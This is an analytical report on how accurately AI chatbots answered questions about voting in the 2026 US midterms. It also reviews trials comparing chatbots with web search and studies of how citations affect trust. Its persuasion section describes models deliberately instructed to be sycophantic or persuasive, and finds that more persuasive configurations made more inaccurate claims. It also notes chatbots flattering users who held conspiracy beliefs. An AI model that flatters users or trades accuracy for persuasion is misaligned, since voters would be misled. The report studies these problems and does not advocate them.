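A language model flagged possible problems, and seven analysts assigned the grades. As a check, analysts independently reviewed a sample of 300. Graders can easily disagree about whether a missing exception makes an answer incomplete, though they will rarely disagree about whether an answer has the wrong date for Election Day.

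The ISD team ran each question only once. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a single result is weak evidence of how often it answers that question correctly. Running each question several times would show this. Averages over many questions are steadier than single results.

Auditors also have to decide which version of a product to test. The ISD team tested the models that people can use for free, with web search switched on. It sent its questions to five of the six through their APIs, which let programmers query a model directly, and typed them into Meta's chatbot by hand. Companies' own apps may include instructions, safeguards or links to voting websites that the APIs lack, so voters may have seen different, possibly better, answers.

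### What the ISD audit found

Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The team judged that the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of these answers in total, could meaningfully mislead a voter.

| Model | Developer | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
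| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 64% | about 50% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 61% | 38% |

Each percentage is based on 150 answers. If those answers were independent random draws, chance could move a score of 64% by nearly 8 points in either direction. The order of the bottom four in English therefore means little, but the gap between them and the top two is too large to be due to chance.

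Muse Spark made the crudest mistake, twice giving Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. Most of the other errors would have been much harder for a voter to spot. In Arizona, voters can fix a mail ballot if officials can't match its signature. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline for this as five business days after the election, which would have been November 10. A temporary law had changed it to five calendar days, or November 8, so a voter who relied on the wrong answer and waited until November 9 would have lost their vote.

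Other outdated answers made voting sound harder than it was. All six models, in at least one of the two languages, answered that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled against this in 2025. Several models also answered that the witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult US citizen has qualified since 2024. The Pennsylvania error would probably do little more than make people more careful with dates, but a Minnesotan who knew no registered voter or notary might have given up.

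The chatbots sometimes left out relevant information that they could give when asked directly. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on their mail ballots, but officials can still verify a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. Voters who don't already know about the rule may therefore never hear of it, which is the problem of not knowing what to ask that the Saarland interviewee raised.

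Differences between states suggest why some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. In Arizona, no model was accurate and complete more than 70% of the time, and the models' scores were close together. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that all the models had trouble finding up-to-date information. In Ohio, the best model scored 83% and the worst 30%, so the information must have been available and some models handled it badly.

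Every model gave worse answers in Spanish than in English. Of the Spanish answers, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. Omissions accounted for about 64% of the drop from English. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so users could not tell from the length that anything was missing. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models answered accurately and completely 42% of the time in Spanish and 77% in English.

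In answers to ordinary questions, 60% of the citations led to government websites. But neither the number nor the type of citations was clearly related to accuracy. Of the two best models, GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sources, while Gemini gave 2,648, only 38% of them to government sources. But only a third of answers with no citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. The researchers think the model probably hadn't searched the web in those cases.

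IFPG audited seven chatbots and search tools later in the campaign. Gardner reports that in a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, close to the ISD's 12%. But IFPG judged that only 5.9% of its answers could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. It counted some errors as harmless, whereas the ISD team treated every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading.

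Error rates on questions about voting also differed widely between products. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, states that Claude gave voters in a Michigan congressional district registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The ISD audit also rated OpenAI's model well above Anthropic's, which makes it less likely that IFPG's ranking is due only to the questions it used. Polls that ask about trust in "AI" as a whole do not capture these differences between products.

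### Correct answers that leave things out

The election group States United asked simpler questions and got better results. Its *AI and Elections* covers 899 responses from ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search. In the first round, in September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In the second round, in January and February 2026, the researchers found no factual errors.

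Differences in questions and grading may explain why this result seems to contradict the ISD audit, which tested an OpenAI model on the same three states (Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania) a few months later. States United asked questions such as "When is the general election in [state]?" and how to vote by mail, but nothing about undated envelopes or signature deadlines. It graded accuracy by checking the statements in each response, so leaving out an exception did not count as an error. At least 79 of the 402 responses in the second round contained no statements to check. During the study, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which cannot be factually wrong in the way a sentence can.

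States United graded completeness separately, and the results were much worse. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its responses and Google's summaries did so in 44.4%. Arizona was the hardest case, since it had at least nine candidates at the time and was still accepting new ones. Readers can't easily notice a missing candidate, because a partial list of real candidates can look complete. Both products relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions and almost never linked to a state's election website.

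ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of its responses, and Google's summaries did so in 55.6% before the change of format. When asked for the nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the site 88.2% of the time, compared with 33.6% for other questions. It had no access to the user's address, and States United argues that it could therefore do little but refer people elsewhere.

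After Google switched to lists of links, States United put Google's rate of mentioning the official site at 0%. That seems too harsh, because the lists shown to a user without an account included an average of 1.6 links to state government pages. The switch did remove the text that might have told a voter which of nearly ten links to open first.

### Firm on fraud myths, loose on details

Chatbots performed best when users raised familiar conspiracy theories. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots with questions about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar claims. They drew the questions from the social media profiles and posts of people who deny election results (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). None of the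 six chatbots endorsed a claim, even when the researchers pressed them.

Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, had expected the chatbots to flatter users by agreeing with them. He told Hendrix (2026) in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that they often praised users' patriotism or sympathized with their suspicions, but still presented facts against the theory.

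In the ISD audit, models similarly refuted 91% of the misleading claims in English and 89% in Spanish, and affirmed only 4 of 300 in English. They did better on specific allegations about past elections than on vaguer worries about voting machines or people collecting other voters' ballots. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest this is because journalists have already debunked the specific claims at length, giving models plenty to draw on. They caution that the results may not hold for a new rumor about a single county. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, also found that chatbots mostly pushed back against foreign governments' false narratives. AI search summaries did so less reliably, though still in most cases.

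The details of the rebuttals were less reliable. Half of the responses in the Brennan Center's study contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations. In Ahmed's example, Claude correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing a single worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

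These figures also show roughly how well a bad citation warns of a factual error. If one response in three had a factual error, one in three had a bad citation and half had at least one of the two, then about one in six had both (1/3 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6). Factual errors therefore appeared in about half of the responses with a bad citation and about a quarter of those without one. These estimates are approximate because the published fractions are rounded. Readers who found a dead link had some reason to be warier, but about half of the responses with factual errors had no citation problems, so working links were not enough to show that a response was accurate.

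Some dead links were unrelated to the quality of the answer. Norden said that many led to pages of the Department of Justice and the federal cybersecurity agency, many of which the Trump administration had taken down.

### The *Washington Post*'s voter guides

In the most local test, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for the *Washington Post* to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* analyzes more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. To make a good guide, a chatbot has to work out which districts an address is in and then find the current candidates in each.

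In the article, 48% of the chatbot's guides did not say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. About 11% of all guides therefore named the wrong district, and about 41% named the right one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the 48% as the rate at which chatbots got basic information wrong, which is more than four times the share of guides that named the wrong district.

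The distinction between wrong and missing districts also affects which chatbot looks best. Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Omitting the district is much safer than naming the wrong one, provided the user notices and looks it up. A voter given the wrong district may compare candidates who will not be on their ballot.

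The chatbots also made mistakes about US Senate races. ChatGPT listed one in Missouri, which had none in 2026, and Claude presented two candidates for state offices in Wyoming as candidates for the US Senate. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the chatbots' errors to voter-guide websites that appeared to be AI-generated. One site put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error and cited the site. Its owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. In such cases the citation is real and supports the answer, so a reader who checks it will become more confident in a false answer.

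Most guides included a warning about possible errors or a suggestion to check an official site, but often only below hundreds of words of confidently stated detail.

### Why the headline rates differ so much

Forum AI, a company that had experts grade chatbots' answers about the news, reported the highest failure rate. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described its test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other topics. The answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

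At least 54% of the election answers therefore failed without containing a factual error. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, lists a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet among the flaws that counted as failures. Those are real faults, but the newsletter's claim that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time" would lead readers to expect false statements at two and a half times the rate Forum AI found. Judging partisan lean is also harder and more disputed than checking a deadline.

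Several audits published enough detail to separate false or outdated statements from everything else they counted as a failure.

| Source | What the chatbots had to do | False or outdated statement | Any failure counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | Answer basic questions about voting and candidates | 0% | no single figure |
| Schaul and Duncan | Name the congressional district for an address | about 11% | about 59%, including no district |
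| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Explain voting rules in ten states | 12% | 29%, including omissions |
| Gardner | Answer common questions about voting logistics | 13.9% | no single figure |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | Explain voting rules in ten states | 18% | 45%, including omissions |
| Hendrix, on the Brennan Center | Respond to fraud myths | about 33% | about 50%, including bad citations |
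| Bloomberg, on Forum AI | Answer questions about elections in the news | nearly 36% | 90%, including bias and poor sources |

Separating the two columns removes the most alarming numbers, but the figures in the first column still range from 0% to 36%. This is partly because some audits asked harder or more local questions. Answer length may also contribute, because most of these audits marked a response as wrong if it contained a single false statement. If each statement independently has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that an answer with *n* statements contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for 5 statements and 33% for 20. A long rebuttal of a conspiracy theory that covers court cases, audits and counting procedures has dozens of chances to be wrong, far more than a one-line answer giving the date of an election.

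The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI's finding that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain "buried factual errors". This may be because long, detailed answers tend to look professional and also contain more statements that could be wrong. The ISD audit found no clear relationship between citations and accuracy, so Forum AI's pattern may not hold for questions about voting rules. Neither result gives voters a reason to trust an answer more because it looks polished.

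The type of question is a better guide to how far to trust an answer than any overall accuracy rate. Voters had little reason to doubt a chatbot that gave the date of the general election or rejected a well-known fraud myth, although Muse Spark got the date wrong. They had much more reason to doubt answers about a recently changed deadline, what happens when a voter makes a mistake, the full list of candidates or the races at a particular address, and still more if the question was in Spanish. Voters can recognize some of these cases without knowing the answer, but they seldom know whether a rule has changed.

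### What has improved since 2024

Audits before the 2024 presidential election had found much worse results. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024), election officials, journalists and AI experts rated 130 responses from five models, including GPT-4, and judged just over half inaccurate and 40% harmful. CBS News reported that four of the five models wrongly answered that voters in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before Election Day, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019. Later in 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology reported that more than a third of five chatbots' answers to questions about voting with a disability included false information, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting.

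No audit has put the 2024 questions to the 2026 products under the same grading rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The early 2024 test, reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, used the models' APIs, and the team acknowledged that the consumer versions might have done better or worse. Still, the share of faulty answers fell from about half (inaccurate) to 12% (inaccurate or outdated), even though the ISD chose its states partly for their difficulty. Differences in method probably don't explain all of that fall. Web search is probably an important reason for it, since even in 2026 answers without citations were usually incomplete.

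OpenAI and Anthropic also announced partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information for each state. The ISD team collected its chatbot answers in June and notes that they may not fully reflect these partnerships. But the *Post* and IFPG were still finding errors in October, and Schaul and Duncan concluded that the partnerships had not prevented significant ones. Meanwhile, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were answering more questions about the midterms, which gave them more opportunities to make errors.

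Audits have led to some improvements. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, on the German state elections of 2024, credits the organization's research with substantially better safeguards against election misinformation in Copilot's German answers. In 2026, Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides after the *Post* showed it the errors, and OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT responded to such requests. The *Post*'s error rates for those two products were therefore already out of date when readers saw them. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring so that the public can see how AI systems affect politics. Without it, voters have to judge chatbots by tests of earlier versions.

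## A British trial of chatbots against web search

An audit measures what chatbots tell people, but not what people believe afterwards, which also depends on what they already knew, how much of the answer they accept and where else they might have looked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, therefore ran trials in which people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became better informed by about the same amount.

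### The survey and the trials

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, reports both the trials and the survey in which 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research the 2024 general election. The researchers weighted the survey by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class to match the UK population. But a survey can't show whether those voters formed accurate beliefs.

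For the trials, the researchers recruited another 2,858 UK residents through Prolific. Participants first rated how far they agreed with factual statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then researched two of the four issues, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, while others searched the web without AI. The researchers used the other two issues to measure how much ratings changed when people simply answered twice.

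The researchers wrote 16 statements on each issue, 8 true and 8 false. One true statement was that Britain's ten warmest years on record have all come since 2002, and one false statement was that the prison population has tripled in ten years. A participant's knowledge counted as improved if they agreed more with the true statements and less with the false ones.

Further trials tested whether GPT-4o would do more harm with different instructions. In one, the researchers gave it the participant's political views and told it to be as sycophantic as possible and to treat the participant as an expert. In another, they told it to argue for a position chosen at random, which matched the participant's view half the time. In this second trial, GPT-4o could use only accurate information and logical arguments, so the trial did not test what a dishonest campaign could do.

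### How close the two groups were

People came to believe true statements more and false ones less, mostly on the issues they had researched. Luettgau and colleagues estimated the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02 in the units of their statistical model, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They found the same pattern across issues, AI models and instructions, including instructions to be sycophantic or persuasive.

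The researchers had decided to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as practically zero. The estimate falls inside that range, but the interval extends beyond it on both sides. The trials therefore found no clear difference, which is slightly weaker than the title's "as effectively as". Any difference was probably small, though, since a value of 0.13 on the model's log-odds scale would change the odds of a higher rating by about 14%.

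Some of the statements were poor tests of knowledge. The researchers marked as true the statement that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, but that figure is about right only for electricity, and most heating and transport still run on gas and oil. They marked as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, though some did. A participant who learned these facts accurately would have lost credit. Both groups rated the same statements, so the mistakes don't obviously favor either group, but they could have added noise that hid a real difference.

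Seeing the statements in advance may also have helped participants, because someone who has just rated a claim about the prison population has a good idea of what to look up. Voters at home get no such list, so the Saarland interviewee's worry about not knowing what to ask would apply much more to them.

The participants also differed from typical voters. About 57% had a university education, under 3% were over 65, and only 6% had never used a chatbot. Nearly twice as many had voted to remain in the European Union as to leave it. People with less education or less practice might ask worse questions, though they might also struggle more with a search engine.

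### How an imperfect source can raise knowledge

It may seem odd that people learn from a source that makes mistakes. But a source only has to be right more often than its users already are. Suppose someone holds the right belief about a share *p* of a set of questions, consults a source that is right about a share *q*, and adopts its answer a fraction *a* of the time, regardless of whether it is right. Afterwards, the share of right beliefs is

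*p* + *a*(*q* − *p*).

This is higher than *p* whenever *q* is higher than *p*. The formula also applies to search, where people open unreliable pages, misread good ones or give up before they find an answer.

Both invented cases below start with a person who answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The chatbot makes more mistakes than web search, but the person adopts more of the chatbot's answers because they are easier to get.

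| | Chatbot | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 80% | 90% |
| Share of answers the person adopts | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Wrong beliefs corrected | 16 | 12 |
| Right beliefs replaced by wrong ones | 6 | 2 |
| Right beliefs afterwards | 70 | 70 |

Both people end up with 70 right beliefs, so a trial that compared averages would find no difference, even though the chatbot user has picked up three times as many new errors. The AISI trials can't rule out this pattern, because they measured average belief, not whether people accepted right answers more readily than wrong ones. They show that using chatbots did not reduce knowledge overall, but there could still have been a good deal of overreliance.

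The formula also shows why the result may not extend to voting rules. On much-discussed issues such as immigration and climate change, *q* is likely to be well above *p*, because models have plenty of training data and many people start with mistaken beliefs. The later American audits found that most problems involved local, conditional or new rules, where *q* is lower.

Asking a chatbot when registration closes can leave voters worse off, even if they had no idea of the date before. People who know that they don't know the deadline have a reason to visit the election office's website, and reading a plausible but wrong date may remove that reason. An average over 16 statements about climate policy doesn't measure how often someone misses the chance to vote as a result.

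### Similar results in other experiments

American experiments support the British result. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantially from Google users in learning or confidence. The comparison with people who had no help makes it clearer that using ChatGPT caused the learning.

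*Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a newer model and a more demanding task. 194 people used either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini to research a familiar debate, such as whether to ban bottled water. They listed arguments for and against before and after their research, then explained their own position. Chatbot users came up with 2.77 new arguments on average and search users with 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' reasoning scores were almost identical, and so was their trust in the information, at 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5.

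However, chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the task, compared with five and a half for search users. They may have found the conversation more engaging or needed the extra time to read long answers. The sample was also too small to detect anything less than a moderate effect, and 68% of participants lived in South Africa, so the experiment adds only a little to the evidence from Britain and America.

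Other research is less reassuring. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen describe a much larger project by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants in online and laboratory studies, which found that people developed shallower knowledge from chatbots than from web search. When the chatbot users wrote advice on the subject, readers were less likely to adopt it. These findings need not contradict the AISI result, because a person can learn that a statement is false without being able to explain why, and agreement on a seven-point scale measures only whether they believe the statement.

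Average gains can also hide differences between groups of users. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala found that chatbots could widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

### When a chatbot is trying to persuade

The most important evidence on the other side comes from a study of chatbots instructed to change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale and rated the models' claims with an automated fact-checker, which they had validated against professional fact-checkers.

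The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and 16% of the claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of changes they could identify would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate. These conversations also contained many more claims, so a participant would have seen about seven inaccurate ones, compared with about one in an average conversation.

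The inaccurate claims appear to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, since among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive. But the errors did not put people off enough to cancel the gain in persuasiveness. Finding a chatbot convincing is therefore a poor sign that its facts are right.

The trade-off has exceptions. When the researchers trained models of different sizes in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. One kind of additional training improved accuracy by about five percentage points without significantly changing how persuasive the models were.

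Hackenburg and Summerfield worked on both the AISI trials and the persuasion study, whose results conflict less than they seem to. In the main AISI trials, people asked questions and the chatbot wasn't arguing for a position. Even the persuasive version was told to stick to the truth. The persuasion study measured changes of opinion and the accuracy of the chatbots' claims, but not whether participants came to believe the false ones. Nobody has yet tracked whether particular false claims made in a persuasive conversation change what people believe. Until someone does, the AISI result is a reasonable guide to what happens when people ask an ordinary chatbot ordinary questions, but a poor guide to the effects of a chatbot that a campaign has set up to win votes.

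More recent evidence suggests that persuasive chatbots have become much more accurate. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, about 60 of the same issues (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They used the earlier study's most persuasive instructions and its fact-checking method, which rated 95.7% of the new model's claims accurate, compared with 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the same instructions. The new model was still persuasive, moving people by 12.6 points when they saw no notice about what it was.

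Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one set of instructions, so their study can't show whether making that model even more persuasive would reduce its accuracy. They also chose issues on which people had proved easy to persuade. And a chatbot can mislead with accurate claims if it leaves out the other side's arguments. A participant in that conversation might do well on a test of true and false statements while knowing only one side of the argument.

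### Local races, longer use and newer chatbots

In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the research, the AI Security Institute acknowledges that the trials covered one country and a handful of models in short sessions. They also covered only national issues. In a race for a school board or a county office, a chatbot may have little to draw on beyond a candidate's own website, and most voters know too little to notice an error. Search might do no better, since it relies on the same few pages, so a trial of local races would need a search group too. The closest evidence comes from *BallotBot*, in which Ash, Galletta and Opocher found that a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide helped people answer in-depth questions about ballot measures, but few local contests have such a guide.

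The trials also don't show what happens over months of use. Regular users might learn which questions a chatbot answers badly, or they might stop checking because they rarely catch a mistake. Some evidence suggests that the effects of a single conversation can last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained. The AISI trials tested participants' knowledge only immediately after they did their research, so it is unknown whether people forget facts from a chatbot faster than facts from a search.

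The chatbots in the AISI trials could not search the web, and the search group saw no AI summaries. Both features are now common, and either could help or hurt users. A summary, for example, saves search users time but may discourage them from opening the sources. If researchers repeated the trial with today's ordinary products, many people in both groups would read answers written by a language model.

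## Do citations earn trust, or only attract it?

Nine of the ten Saarland interviewees wanted references, and chatbots that search the web now usually provide them. These links may help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or they may just make every answer look well supported. In the largest experiment so far, links raised trust slightly, and bad links raised it about as much as good ones.

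### Zero, one or five citations

On March 13, 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 Prolific users each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). The chatbot was a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4, with its answers cut to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations, which were either valid or random.

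The citations were small numerals after the answer, and participants could hover over each one to see a web address. For valid citations, the program searched Google for pages relevant to the finished answer and used the top results. For random citations, it used addresses it had found for other people's questions, so an answer about tax could cite a page about astronomy.

| Citations shown | Answers rated | Average trust | People who checked at least one |
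|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,064 | 7.73 | none to check |
| 1 | 959 | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| 5 | 1,017 | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one did. Random citations lowered trust by 0.27 points compared with valid ones.

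Ding and colleagues concluded that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. Subtracting the penalty for random citations from the gain for having citations leaves an increase of just over 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Valid and random citations looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them, which participants did for fewer than one answer in ten. For these checks to account for the whole penalty, trust in each checked answer would have had to fall by nearly three points. But where participants checked random citations, trust averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. The people who got random citations may have been less trusting to begin with. The analysis treated 3,040 ratings as independent although each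 person gave about ten, which makes chance differences between groups look more certain than they are.

### One bad link among several

A much larger American experiment also found that links raise trust, but by less. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 adults nine answers that Google's AI search had written in January 2024. Five concerned policy debates, such as whether gun control affects crime, and the rest covered inflation, jobs, vaccines and climate change. Participants rated each answer on accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7. People who saw the answers with links scored them 0.09 points higher than people who saw no links, and were slightly more willing to share them with a friend.

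For seven of the answers, the researchers also made versions in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each person in the group with links saw three of these. The bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers concluded that even invalid and hallucinated references create trust. But the other links in each answer still worked, so the test shows only that people overlook one bad source among several. They might react differently if every source were fake.

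Google's answer about fighting inflation mistakenly recommended increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against *deflation*, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". This was one of only three answers for which links significantly raised trust.

Participants paid some attention to the links, spending about six seconds longer on each answer that had them. They spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but Li and Aral found no evidence that people noticed a bad link even in that answer.

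### What it means when someone checks

Ding and colleagues based their experiment on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that people who trust someone monitor them less. They therefore predicted that people would trust an answer more if they could check it, but that checking it would be a sign of lower trust. They also drew on the principle of social proof, by which people take others' apparent approval as a reason to accept something. A citation can work this way even if nobody opens it, because it suggests that someone else supports the answer.

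Participants gave lower trust ratings when they checked citations. The experiment can't show whether doubt led them to check or the web address made them doubtful, because participants chose when to check. The measure of checking was also crude. It counted moving the mouse over a citation numeral, which revealed only the web address and may sometimes have been accidental. Accidents are more likely with more numerals, which may partly explain why participants shown five citations were more likely to check. Finding a random citation also did not significantly reduce participants' trust in later answers.

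The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, based on a survey in six countries, found the opposite relationship. Among people who trusted AI answers in search results, 46% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The report suggests that people may click to learn more, or may come to trust the answers because the sources match. Someone who distrusts AI answers may also just scroll past them, so checking sources is an unreliable sign of distrust.

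### How often people open the links

People seem to open links in AI answers far less often than they say they do. In the same survey, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked through. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed 68,879 different Google searches from the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked a link in the AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. If a third of users clicked even half the time, the rate would be above 15%.

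Users also clicked ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, against 15% without one) and were more likely to end their browsing session (26% against 16%). The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, since they appeared more often for long searches and questions, which people may treat differently anyway. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so some users may have seen a different page. It also counted clicks on no more than three links per summary. Even so, the true rate is unlikely to be near 33%.

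The browsing data cover all subjects, and people may check more carefully before they vote. The data also concern search summaries, not chatbots. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. The survey was part of a study for online publishers, who lose visitors when people don't click.

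Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, users open a link for one answer in ten, and half of the pages linked from wrong answers would expose the mistake. On average, users would catch one of the 20 wrong answers. If links also make users slightly more willing to accept answers they don't check, users could easily accept more wrong answers than they would without links. Underreliance would fall and overreliance would rise, but users would be little or no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

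### Why political questions got higher ratings

Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 label each question as political or not. Participants trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than other answers, which is surprising given how many people tell pollsters that they distrust AI on politics. The researchers suggest that people often word political questions to fit what they already believe, and so get answers they like. For example, someone who asks why a tax cut failed will probably get a list of reasons it failed.

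That may well happen, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers read the questions and answers but did not ask participants what they believed about each subject. The difference was also barely statistically significant. Factual questions got ratings 0.37 points higher than others, and a question could be both political and factual. Since the researchers analyzed the two labels separately, some of the extra trust in political answers may have come from easy factual questions, such as who holds an office.

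An experiment in which participants could not choose the wording offers better evidence on agreement. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, analyzed ratings from 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative. Each person saw screenshots of six chatbot answers, on healthcare, the environment, guns, abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, with either three citations or none, and each participant saw all six combinations once.

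Participants rated the chatbot's performance (its competence and reliability) and its morality, which included honesty and good intentions. On a seven-point scale, they trusted its performance about 0.55 points more when the answer matched their politics than when it opposed them, and its morality about 0.97 points more. Moderate answers received ratings nearly as high as matching ones. Citations had no significant effect on either rating, whether or not the answer matched the participant's politics.

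Agreement therefore mattered much more than citations, although this experiment was too small to detect an effect as slight as the 0.09 points Li and Aral measured. The researchers also inferred agreement from people's general politics, so a liberal who opposes stricter gun laws would have counted as agreeing with the liberal answer on guns. Participants saw only screenshots and could not open the links, so the experiment tested only the effect of displaying citations.

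Li and Aral's results by topic mostly fit this pattern. Links did not significantly raise trust in answers on gun control, immigration, taxes or healthcare, but they did for police oversight, which is also divisive. People with a firm opinion may judge an answer by its conclusion, or distrust the sources as much as the answer.

### What a link reveals about an answer's origin

Users who ask for sources may want to know where the chatbot got its information, or whether a reliable source says the same thing. A link may show only the second. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even the valid links didn't show where the answer came from, because the program searched for them after GPT-4 had written the answer. A participant would naturally have assumed that the answer came from those pages.

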